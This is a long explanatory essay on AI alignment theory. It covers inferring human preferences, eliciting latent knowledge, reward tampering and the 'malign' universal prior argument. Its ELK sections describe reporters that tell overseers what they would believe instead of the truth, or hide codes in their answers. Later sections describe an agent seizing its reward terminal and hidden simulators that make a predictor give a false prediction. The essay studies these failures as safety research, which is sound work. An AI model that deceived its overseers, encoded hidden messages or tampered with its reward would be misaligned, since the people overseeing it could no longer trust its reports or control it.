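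Looking inside the brain could provide evidence that behaviour doesn't. The appendix to the 2018 paper describes Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win and think that the cards favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These aims are opposites, but both lead her to call. She wants to win if her brain works out the odds from the cards and calls when they are good, and she wants to flatter Bob if it judges his manner and calls when her chances look poor.

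This works only if the learner can tell which process in the brain is the estimate of winning and which is the aim. In Ruth's case, a scan might show one process that responds to the sight of cake and another to thoughts of her health. The scan alone can't show whether the first is a want or an interference with what she wants. But it does narrow the options, because the indifferent and greedy pairs don't describe anything that happens in her head.

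A learner could also take its normative assumptions from many people's judgements about one another. A language model that already predicts people well may need only a short description to pick out those judgements. Small assumptions may therefore be enough for ordinary cases like Ruth's, where most people would agree. The theorems rule out recovering her wants from her policy and simplicity alone, but they don't rule out doing so with these richer sources.

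### Learning the planner from known rewards

Another option is to study people whose rewards are already known, learn how they plan, and apply the result to everyone else. Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). One of their methods trained a neural network to predict policies from known rewards. Given a new policy, the method searched for the reward that would make the network predict that policy. It worked only in small artificial worlds and ran into considerable practical difficulties.

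Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the planner and train a network to predict the reward of any given state directly from a few examples of someone's behaviour. The network came close to the highest possible score on the 2019 benchmark and also handled simulated robot tasks with arbitrarily bad demonstrations. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method infers rewards as well as the behaviour allows.

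The proof assumes that the training data contain true rewards and that people behave the same way when the model is trained and when it is used. An experimenter can satisfy the first condition in a game by paying players for points. Nobody can look up Ruth's true reward for cake, so somebody would have to judge it, and the normative assumptions would enter through those labels. A planner learned from paid games may also fail to describe how she behaves in her kitchen.

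If the learner knows a person's bias, the bias can even help it infer what the person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with rewards on either side of a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, and so reveals nothing about them. An overoptimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which shows the learner which reward is larger.

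*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the person's policy stays the same, and infers the preferences of someone who is still learning. This approach would suit Ruth if she were gradually finding out how cake affects her sleep.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the planner can distort the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, for the standard models, there is no general guarantee that the distortion will be small. A learner can misjudge β, the reliability of a person's choices, without harm. But if it is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about how actions change the world, the inferred reward can be almost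 unrelated to the true one.

Discounting causes trouble when rewards cancel out. Suppose entering a room earns 990,000 points and leaving it one step later loses 1,000,000. For someone who values each step at 0.99 of the one before, the later loss is equivalent to losing 990,000 points now, so a visit to the room is worth nothing. A learner that assumes this rate can't tell whether the person's reward includes this gain and loss. For someone with a rate of 0.98, the later loss is equivalent to losing only 980,000 now, so the same visit is worth 10,000 points.

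The theorems cover worst cases, showing that some reward functions lead to large errors but not that most do. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding strange rewards might avoid the problem, but that would be another assumption about what people want. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed model is wrong, the learner still arrives at a well-defined reward. The mistake therefore may not show in the result.

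Recent positive results assume that people's errors are limited. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers people who are not quite rational, provided that a reward close to their true one explains their behaviour in every environment. It doesn't cover Ruth if she really cares more about her health than about cake, because the reward that explains her evenings puts cake first.

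Missing information causes similar errors. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, warns that an inferred reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. If Ruth eats cake because her flatmate baked it and would be hurt by a refusal, a learner that doesn't know this will infer that she loves cake. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds that behaviour only partly reveals what an agent believes about the world, so watching Ruth eat the cake may not show whether she thinks it is sugar-free.

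Even a correctly inferred reward may not transfer to a new environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, with a correct standard model of the planner, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the machine uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. In a new environment, rewards that previously led to the same behaviour may lead to different behaviour. The 2026 survey cites a proof that observing people in environments where actions have sufficiently different effects can guarantee transfer, but the machine still needs to know the planner.

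The way people discount future rewards raises a further problem. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + t), describes people better than exponential discounting does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. At the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount this way, inverse reinforcement learning generally can't recover enough of the reward to identify the best policy.

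It isn't even clear what "best" means for such a person. Ruth may plan in the morning to skip the cake but prefer in the evening to eat it, even though her reward function and discounting rule haven't changed. A designer needs a normative assumption to decide which preference counts.

Identifying the right planner-reward pair would also not be enough to make the machine safe to obey. Mindermann and Armstrong consider a machine that can replace a person's policy with another. If Ruth doesn't fully maximise her own reward, the machine can get more of it for her by turning her into a perfect maximiser than by leaving her to choose. Planner-reward pairs don't separately represent her right to run her own life, so her reward function would have to include it.

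## Will a learner model the thing labelled or the person who labels it?

A learner that predicts people's labels perfectly must also predict their mistakes. Solomonoff's convergence theorem concerns the process that produces the data, and when the data are labels, that process includes the person who writes them. If care-home staff mark a day as good whenever a resident is too sedated to complain, a learner that predicts their marks correctly will predict "good" for such a day.

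Random mistakes usually do little harm, because a learner can't predict where they will occur. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) describes a model trained on 8.6 million pixels of a flawed crop map. When people checked the land independently, they agreed with 69.3% of the map's "cultivated" labels but 86% of the model's. A mislabelled field still looks like its true class in satellite images, so the model followed the general pattern instead of the wrong label. If the map had consistently mislabelled a whole type of land, the model would have learned the mistake.

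Ordinary testing can miss consistent labelling errors. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) reports experiments in which models still appeared to perform well with up to 25% of the labels wrong, because the test labels contained the same systematic errors.

A trained network may still contain information about which labels are wrong. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) examines networks that had learned to reproduce 99–100% of the wrong labels in their training data. The method uses the direction in which each example would push the network's parameters. Given one wrong label and one right one, it ranks the wrong one as more suspect about 95% of the time. Finding wrong labels would presumably be harder if the labellers had made the same mistake in every similar case, because no correct examples would contradict it.

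### Two reporters for a vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the problem of getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate it with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes recent camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure then picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

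One such series of actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine, but to predict it correctly, the predictor would probably have to represent the screen and the theft somewhere in its calculations.

The designers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases that people understand, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two very different reporters give all the right answers in training:

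- The direct translator finds the parts of the predictor's model that correspond to human concepts and reads the answer from them. If the predictor tracks what is at each position, the translator checks the positions inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes the predicted video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

When the screen hides a theft, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If the trainers mislabel even one training case, the simulator fits the data better because it copies the error. If they label every case correctly, the learner's prior or the details of training determine which reporter it learns.

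*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the problem is the reporter's structure, because the reporter reaches its own conclusions from the video instead of using the predictor's. This problem can arise even if the simulator has no wish to please people. A reporter that reasons somewhat differently from people could also answer every training question correctly and fail on harder ones.

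### Which reporter is shorter?

The human simulator has to contain a person's model of the world and a method of reasoning with it, while the translator only has to specify where each human concept is in the predictor. The translator may still be longer because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, its length can grow with the predictor, whereas the simulator's depends only on the human model.

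Suppose the human model contains 20,000 concepts, and a program for the simulator takes 10 million bits. Locating each human concept might take 100 bits if the predictor's concepts resemble ours, or 1,000 bits if they don't.

| Predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Prior favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar concepts | 2 million bits | 10 million bits | Translator, by 8 million bits |
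| Unfamiliar concepts | 20 million bits | 10 million bits | Simulator, by 10 million bits |
| Unfamiliar concepts, plus a ready-made model of human judges | 20 million bits | 5,000 bits | Simulator, by almost 20 million bits |

The preference reverses at 500 bits per concept. Christiano and colleagues give the example of counting the people in a room when the predictor represents only low-level physics. The translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid bodies and people. They admit that the example isn't very realistic, and that the physical world has only finite complexity.

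The last row applies the pointer argument from the discussion of human values. A predictor that has learned to predict people may already contain a model of what they will believe, so the simulator only has to refer to it. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* also mentions this possibility. With such a model available, the simulator would be shorter even in the first row.

Designers could train a separate reporter for each question. If the question about the diamond involves only ten concepts, the translator takes 10,000 bits even in the second row, while the simulator may still need most of the human model. This helps a lot with these numbers, but Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit on how complex even a single translation could become. It also doesn't help in the third row, where the simulator takes only 5,000 bits.

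### Penalties on time and on late information

A penalty on computation time, like the one in the speed prior, might favour the translator, because the predictor has already computed what happened, while the simulator still has to run inference in the human model. But a large predictor can make translation slow. Suppose the simulator needs 10¹² steps per question and the translator needs one step for each variable in the predictor. With a billion variables, the translator is a thousand times faster than the simulator, but with 10¹³ variables it is ten times slower.

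Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less convincing than the one about length. Reasoning in the human model can be very hard, while the translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. If the training questions were hard enough for the simulator but still easy to translate, the penalty might work. Not every hard question would work, since an encrypted message could be too hard for both reporters. They leave the search for suitable questions to further research.

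Another proposal penalises reporters for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor can work out that a thief took the diamond before it works out the final video, which the simulator needs. But suppose the thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond is certain to be safe or people are certain to believe it is safe finishes earlier than an honest one.

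Better training data also has limits. A person could tamper with the vault in a way that other people would miss and then label the result correctly. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get this case wrong. A reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks every trick a person could think of, would get it right but still miss a trick that depends on physics nobody understands.

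### What the prize proposals added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. ARC found a counterexample to each of the main approaches.

One approach rewards a reporter for giving different answers when the predictor's internal state differs, even if the videos are identical. A simulator can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers then vary for reasons unrelated to what happened.

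Other proposals reward answers that help a second AI with a task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. A reporter could get this reward by hiding a code in its choice of words. If the designers allow only yes-or-no answers, the reporter could hide the code in answers that nobody can check, such as claims about the dark side of the moon.

Sam Marks proposed that small changes in the world should cause only small changes in the answers. In a series of thefts, the screen might go up in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The simulator's answer then suddenly changes from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing about the theft has changed. However, it is difficult to measure how small a change is inside the predictor. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters the text but greatly changes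 what it describes.

Other proposals involve training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors and requiring each reporter to differ only slightly from the one before. An honest reporter for a simple predictor might then remain honest as the predictor improves. This could fail if a predictor starts modelling the world in a completely new way, because adding a human simulator for the new part might take fewer bits than adding a translator.

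ARC looks for methods that work in the worst case, so a counterexample only has to be possible. Its counterexamples show that the proposals are not guaranteed to work, but they don't show that ordinary training usually produces a simulator.

### Does the translator really grow so complex?

Critics have questioned the claim that the simulator stays the same size while the translator grows. The simulator that matters most would copy judges who have had as much AI help as the designers can provide. More computing power for the predictor would also mean more for the AI assistants, so the judges would understand more and the simulator would grow too. One reply is that the complexity of the best human understanding may have a limit, even with unlimited help.

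Another argument limits how complex an honest translator needs to be. If the predictor uses a fact to improve its predictions, the fact must affect its calculations somewhere, so the translator shouldn't need to be much more complex than the predictor and the human model together. But some answers need further calculation. A predictor might represent the diamond's position and the vault's walls without ever calculating whether the diamond is inside the vault, and harder questions could need much longer calculations.

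Limiting the translator's length wouldn't be enough, because the simulator could still be shorter. Nobody has measured how their lengths compare for a large model.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, reach a related result without comparing lengths. They call an answer honest if it reports what the system considers most probable, and they study systems that act optimally however conditions change. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every such system gives the answers that the evaluator would accept, including the mistaken ones.

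A learner may model the person who labels even when every training label is correct. Suppose engineers correctly label every program in a training set as working or faulty, but would miss some subtle faults in other programs. A system that reports whether a program works and one that reports what the engineers would conclude then both get perfect scores in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no preference between equally capable systems may produce either one.

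A simplicity prior does favour some hypotheses over others, so the theorem doesn't settle which hypothesis it would favour here. The proof also assumes that the system and its designers describe the world with the same variables, so it leaves out the problem of translating between different descriptions. A prior that favours honest reporters could avoid the result, but the designers would need a reason to think that their prior favours them.

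### What a reward refers to

The same ambiguity affects agents that learn from rewards. Suppose an agent runs the care home, and every evening an inspector types a score into a terminal, which passes it to the agent as a reward. One hypothesis is that the reward measures how well the residents are doing. Another is that it equals the number stored in the terminal. As long as the inspector judges well and nobody tampers with the terminal, both hypotheses predict the same rewards.

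The agent could test the two hypotheses by changing the stored number on a bad day. A high reward would then be strong evidence against the intended hypothesis, while the hypothesis about the terminal would fit any result. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent can never rule out the hypothesis that the reward itself is what its designers wanted, so it has an incentive to take control of the reward.

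Cohen's later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, sets out the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, including about where its reward comes from.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result.
3. Its prior isn't strongly biased against the sensor hypothesis.
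4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents if winning is possible.

Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent would cause everyone to die if it plans far ahead and meets all six conditions. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains that the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

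Simplicity matters for the third assumption. Cohen grants that an agent that has only seen chess boards would probably favour the intended hypothesis. "The world is a chess board, and winning brings reward" has a much shorter description than a model of the Earth containing a computer that simulates chess and stores the result in memory. But an agent that does useful work in the real world already needs a model of that world, so both hypotheses can be short additions to that model.

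A few tests could overcome a moderate bias against the sensor hypothesis. If that hypothesis were 50 bits longer than its rival and each test gave 10 bits of evidence for it, five tests would make the two hypotheses equally probable. To prevent this, the designers would need a much larger bias or a way to make the tests impossible or hard to run.

Critics dispute whether advanced agents would try to maximise reward. In training, reward strengthens whatever calculations led to it, and these need not include any aim of getting reward. People can guess that a drug would feel extremely good and still refuse it, because they know it would change what they care about. Cohen replies that people have inborn drives as well as learned ones, so they are a poor guide to agents trained only by reward. He also argues that an agent that does well in unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each, must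 be trying to find out what produces reward and then doing it.

Cohen's example shows that such an agent must learn what earns points, but not that it would value the points over everything else. The argument is strongest for agents like AIXI, which by definition choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Applying it to trained networks requires separate evidence that they plan to maximise reward.

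### Universal agents without a reward signal

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace AIXI's reward signal with a utility function that scores an entire history of actions and observations. Their agent keeps the universal prior and maximises this function. They were partly motivated by the concern that AIXI would seek power whatever rewards its creators gave it.

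The utility function has to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can change its value only slightly. Otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time at step t earns 1 − 1/t, waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing it earns nothing. Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy exists for every continuous utility function.

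Some programs in the universal prior stop producing output, so there must also be a rule for scoring histories that break off. Under one interpretation, the missing probability is the probability that the agent dies. Under another, it represents complete ignorance about what comes next, and the history is scored by assuming the worst continuation.

Whether a broken-off history means death or ignorance can change what the agent does. Suppose action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 if a broken-off history means death. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step, and always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing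 probability matches a real chance of death.

Removing the reward signal removes the terminal as a target, but the utility function still scores the agent's actions and observations rather than the world directly. A function that gives a high score whenever the camera shows the diamond would also give a high score if the agent put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To avoid this, the designer would have to specify how to tell from the agent's actions and observations whether the diamond is really there, which is what the direct translator was supposed to do.

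## Could the shortest programs contain agents with aims of their own?

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be "malign". Some of the shortest programs that fit our observations may simulate universes, and intelligent beings could evolve in them. If those beings worked out that someone was using the prior to make decisions, they could arrange for their program to predict correctly until an important decision and then output whatever served their aims.

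### How the argument works

Suppose people feed a camera's output to a Solomonoff predictor and act on its predictions. One program that predicts the camera, which we can call the direct program, simulates our universe from the beginning and reads off what the camera records. As Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), simulating the universe may take fewer bits than simulating only the Earth, because the early universe may be simpler to describe than the Earth and the prior doesn't penalise running time. But the direct program also has to specify where in the universe the camera is.

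Christiano's argument describes a rival to it:

1. A short program runs a simple universe for a very long time.
2. Intelligent beings evolve there, spread, and discover the laws of their universe.
3. They realise that programs running their universe have weight in the universal prior, and that someone elsewhere may be relying on that prior.
4. They simulate other universes to find important decisions of this kind and the data that the predictor will have received.
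5. They write out these data, followed by a false continuation, somewhere that a short program would read.

A program that runs the agents' universe and reads from that place fits everything the camera has recorded so far, so the data don't rule it out.

Xu illustrates the detour with an imaginary version of Python that ignores every letter unless it appears ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this version is to write the command that runs ordinary Python, repeating each letter ten times, and then write the rest in ordinary Python. If this version had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, nearly all short programs would bypass them. Similarly, the shortest description of our camera's record may be an indirect one that first describes another universe.

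The beings can't see what a program prints, so they have to guess which part of their world it reads. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. A program might print the state of one cell at regular intervals. Beings in this world could guess that cells near the starting pattern have the shortest descriptions, take control of those cells, and use many other places at once.

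The beings also don't need to know whether a mark will be read as a 0 or a 1. They write the data our camera has already produced, then the next bit they want us to expect. A program that swaps the 0s and 1s gets the past data wrong and loses its weight, so the remaining programs read the marks as intended.

In 2018 Vlad Mikulik reduced the argument to one premise. For some strings, a program containing a reasoner who decides to output the string takes fewer bits to specify than the string's natural source. For those strings, most of the probability comes from the program containing the reasoner. Mikulik found the premise plausible for some strings but doubted that it holds for most.

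### Does a hidden aim make a program longer?

A program that predicts correctly at first and then misleads us might seem to need extra bits to specify when to switch, as the rule that stops alternating after eight symbols does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this argument to defend a proposed AI that would explain and predict without having goals. It argues that instructions for an agent would lengthen a theory and so lower its prior, and that pursuing another aim would probably make the theory's predictions worse.

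Xu replies that the program contains only the laws of a universe, a starting pattern and a rule for reading the output. The plan to mislead us comes from beings who evolve when the program runs, so the switch doesn't have to be written into it, just as a short program for π doesn't have to list the digits. The beings also have a reason to predict accurately until the decision arrives, so the earlier data don't count against the program. The argument from extra bits may still work for the AI it was written for. That AI's theories are networks of causes with few direct links, and an agent would have to be added to them piece by piece.

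### Comparing the lengths

Wei Dai compared the two programs term by term, in a comment that Cole Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Dai assumes that both universes follow the same deterministic laws and differ only in how they start:

direct program: K(physics) + K(our starting conditions | physics) + K(pointer to our planet)

program with simulators: K(physics) + K(their starting conditions | physics) + K(pointer to the simulation)

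The simulators' physics is the same as ours, and their starting conditions need not take more bits to describe. Their computers, knowledge and motives add no bits, because these arise as the program runs. Dai concludes that each simulation has about as much weight as the real planet. If the simulators run a trillion simulations, together these far outweigh the real planet.

Wyeth denies that a trillion simulations get a trillion times the weight of one. Each needs its own pointer, and by Kraft's inequality a trillion different pointers must average at least about 40 bits. The pointer must also pick out a simulation that matches our history. If the simulators run many kinds of world, this may take as many bits as describing our universe directly. Wyeth therefore reduces the comparison to whether the simulators' physics takes more bits to describe than a pointer to the observer's place in our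 universe.

The simulators can save bits on that pointer. The direct program has to pick out a camera attached to a predictor from all the places the data might have come from, including the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The simulators care only about places where someone makes decisions, so they have fewer places to choose from.

Xu adds two savings. The simulators can ignore universes whose version of the prior gives their own universe little weight. This saves 20 to 30 bits if between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version. The simulators can also ignore unimportant decisions, which saves another 10 bits if one decision in 1,000 is important.

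The table combines these terms. Xu estimates that the simulators' universe might need 4 bytes for the rules of the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for reading the output, or 112 bits in all. The 10 bits in the second row come from assuming that one such civilisation in 1,000 attempts the plan. The other figures are invented.

| | Direct program | Program with simulators |
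|---|---|---|
| Simulators' universe and how to read it | 0 bits | 112 bits |
| Simulators attempt the plan | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| Our physics and starting conditions | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| Which record in our universe | 250 bits | 120 bits |
| Total | 750 bits | 742 bits |

The prior favours the simulators by 8 bits, or 256 to 1. If their targeting saved 100 bits instead of 130, it would favour the direct program by 22 bits, or about four million to 1. The simulators must save more than 122 bits to be favoured. Xu's two savings account for 30 to 40 of those bits, so the rest would have to come from considering only places with observers.

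These estimates are too uncertain to settle the question. Xu's full range for the simulators' universe is 10 to 1,000 bytes. At 1,000 bytes, that universe would take 8,000 bits to specify, and the program containing the simulators would be thousands of bits longer than its rival. Nobody has shown that an 8-by-8 pattern in the Game of Life can lead to intelligent life.

A program might also target important decisions without any simulators. It could search through universes for places where someone uses the prior to decide something important, then print what that person's sensors record. In an exchange with Christiano, one critic guessed that this would take about 30 bits, compared with 96 for going through simulators. Christiano expected the route through simulators to take fewer bits, because they can deliberately build something that is even easier for a short program to find. Both were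 guessing, and the 66-bit gap between the critic's figures corresponds to a factor of about 70 billion billion in prior weight.

### What the simulators would have to know and want

The blogger nostalgebraist objected in 2024 that the simulators couldn't do what the argument requires. The universal prior is uncomputable, so beings in a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses it exactly and can only study people who use approximations. But someone who needs an answer by a deadline would choose an approximation that favours fast programs, and a program that runs a universe for billions of years before printing anything is extremely slow. The simulators could therefore influence the exact prior, but perhaps not the approximations people actually use.

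Self-reference is also a problem. If an approximation does include the simulators' universe, a full simulation of it has to include the simulators running that simulation, and each level runs more slowly than the one above. By the time the simulation reached the moment when a program reads the simulators' output, that moment would be far in their past.

Defenders reply that the simulators only need to understand the prior, not run it. Similarly, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what makes the government trust an adviser, and exploit that, without simulating the other nine. Nostalgebraist answered that small errors in a model of a self-referring system may have large effects. This seems the weakest part of the argument as it stands. In Xu's strategy, for example, the simulators look for a universe that uses a suitable version of the prior, but no computable universe uses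 any version exactly.

The time at which the program starts reading may also take many bits to specify. Intelligent life takes a long time to evolve, and a typical 60-digit number of steps takes about 200 bits to write. Xu replies that some large numbers, such as 10⁶⁰, have much shorter descriptions, and the simulators can wait for one of those. The direct program also has to specify a starting time. A program could instead start reading at a signal that would never occur naturally, which would let the simulators choose the time.

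The simulators must also want to influence other universes enough to simulate us with computing power they could use for things they value at home. Xu argues that this could be worthwhile because the computing power needed is roughly fixed, while the number of universes they might influence is large. Wyeth suspects that caring about all mathematically possible universes is a philosophical mistake.

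Even if many civilisations tried this, their aims might not cancel out. Xu argues that weight falls so quickly with program length that one simple universe may dominate, and that different civilisations may care about different decisions. If there were 100 equally weighted civilisations, each could act with a probability of 1% and expect a hundredth of the gains. Wyeth thinks such coordination would be difficult, because the civilisations can't compute the prior and may find it hard to reason about one another.

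Each important moment that passes without interference reduces the weight the predictor gives to the simulators. Wyeth argues that moments with short descriptions become rarer as the record grows, so a predictor should eventually learn that nobody is going to interfere. But this could take many years, and the bound on total error allows one false prediction at a late and critical moment. Dai thinks the simulators need not lose weight, because they could stop each simulation soon after interfering and start another from a history in which nothing had yet gone wrong.

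### A prior that leaves out its own computer

Wyeth used to reject the argument for a simpler reason. If the best way of weighing evidence implies that we are probably in a simulation, we should believe it, and the simulators aren't attacking anyone. On that view, calling the prior malign would mean only that the truth was unpleasant.

Wyeth partly changed this view after conversations at a conference, particularly with the researcher Sam Eisenstat. The universal prior is a distribution over strings of bits, and it gives no extra weight to strings that reach a computer. But we know before seeing any data that whatever makes predictions about our universe is a physical device inside it. The direct program needs extra bits to encode this fact, while the program with simulators does not, because the simulators look only for predictors.

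Suppose that 100 of the table's 250 bits for locating the record are needed only to specify that it belongs to a predictor somebody built. A person who takes this for granted would count 650 bits for the direct program and favour it by 92 bits, while the universal prior would still favour the simulators by 8 bits. It would then be wrong to treat the prior's result as simply the truth about our situation.

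*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the general difficulty. Standard models of rational action treat an agent as separate from its environment, so it can model that environment in full detail and never has to reason about itself. A real agent is part of the world it models, so its model has to fit inside that world.

Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. The simulators need a simple universe, quickly evolving life, a lot of computing power and an unusual motive, and even then the prior wouldn't give their simulation much more weight than other hypotheses. Any real robot would also have to use an approximation of the prior, to which the argument may not apply.

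### The same argument without short programs

David Matolcsi argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the case for malign predictions doesn't depend on the universal prior. In Matolcsi's example, humanity asks an honest AI whether its president will be happier in ten years if humanity fights some aliens or gives in to them. Fighting is clearly the better choice. But the AI reasons that other civilisations need few resources to simulate an AI facing such a question, so it is probably in a simulation. It also reasons that typical simulators share the aliens' values and would show it a satisfied president only if it recommended giving in. It therefore predicts that the president will be happier if humanity gives in.

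This scenario does not depend on program length. Matolcsi brings in the universal prior only because an infinite universe contains infinitely many real and simulated cases, and comparing them requires weighting them. Under this prior, simulators gain weight by living in a simple universe, at a place with a short description, rather than by running many copies.

Matolcsi blames the question people asked the AI. They wanted to know which choice was better but asked which outcome was more probable. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated cases for every real one, but a real decision affects a million times as much. A case then has only about a 0.1% chance of being real, but real cases account for 99.9% of the stakes. An AI that weighed outcomes by their importance would answer as if the case were real.

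This explains why a predictor can be manipulated under many different priors. Wyeth's point still matters, because the universal prior may give the simulators weight that a better prior would not. Weighing outcomes by importance requires the AI to know what is important. If it learns this by predicting a human teacher's behaviour, simulators who can distort its predictions about the teacher can also distort the values it learns. A commenter made this point under Jessica Taylor's essay *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017).

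### Can a different prior avoid the problem?

Taylor's essay considers a "naturalized" form of induction, which would account for the predictor being a physical device. This would remove the advantage that Wyeth describes, but aliens could then build many real predictors and feed them data like ours, so that most predictors with our data would belong to aliens. The aliens could also use real planets as "zoos", with tiny machines that alter what people do at the crucial moment.

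The designers could give more weight to predictors on natural planets because their decisions affect more of the universe. But the designers would have to know in advance which parts of the universe matter, and aliens could exploit any mistake by giving their zoos control over a region that only seems important. Taylor was pessimistic that designers could get this right before they had a working predictor.

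Taylor doubts that the speed prior, which penalizes running time, would be enough to exclude agents with their own aims. The penalty would seem to rule out programs that simulate whole universes, but a program could estimate the chance that Earth is a zoo by abstract reasoning, without simulating any aliens. A commenter on Wyeth's essay prefers a predictor that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time, and points out that a similar regret bound still holds. Another commenter replied that such limits would probably exclude a full simulation of our own universe. The predictor would then have to rely on efficient shortcuts, which might include reasoners with goals, and the bound would still permit a late false prediction.

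The commenter who raised the problem of the human teacher also suggested letting hypotheses refer to the predictor's own source code in very few bits. "The place where this code is running" would then be a short way to specify a location. This could remove most of the 250 bits that the direct program in the table uses to find the right record.

Vanessa Kosoy has developed a more thorough alternative called infra-Bayesian physicalism. Infra-Bayesianism replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. In an example from AXRP podcast episode 14 (2022), an ordinary Bayesian might treat every odd-numbered bit of a sequence as a fair coin flip, while an infra-Bayesian's set can also include a source in which only a third of those bits are 1s. *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, which looks for other priors without hidden agents, mentions combining this kind of uncertainty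 with a rule that chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome.

In the physicalist version, a hypothesis describes the universe instead of the stream of data that reaches the agent, so it needs no rule connecting the two. Kosoy argues that this removes the simulators' enormous advantage in length, but not the simulators themselves. Christiano agrees that they lose one advantage but doubts that this solves the problem. As of February 2026, the LessWrong index *Malign Prior Arguments* listed ten posts on the debate, the latest by Wyeth.

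### What would settle the question?

Wyeth concludes only that the argument "isn’t obviously logically flawed". Anyone trying to prove or refute it formally would first have to specify which universal machines the result covers. If a universe with suitable simulators exists, a designer could build a machine with a one-bit code for their program, as with the shortcut for the switching rule. The designer could also build a machine that gives the one-bit code to the direct program instead. The prior would be malign for this record only on the first machine, so no result can hold for every universal machine.

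On a fixed machine, comparing two programs isn't enough, because M adds up the weights of all of them. Let B be the total weight, at the moment of decision, of the programs that fit the data and make the simulators' false prediction. Let G be the total weight of the other programs that fit. The share of the prediction that the simulators control is

B / (B + G)

Proving that this share is large would require a lower limit on B and an upper limit on G. For the lower limit, someone would have to describe a particular universe and show that beings evolve there, choose this decision and reproduce our data correctly. For the upper limit, they would have to show that no short direct program exists. This is very hard, because Chaitin proved that every consistent formal theory has a fixed limit above which it cannot prove the complexity of any particular string to lie.

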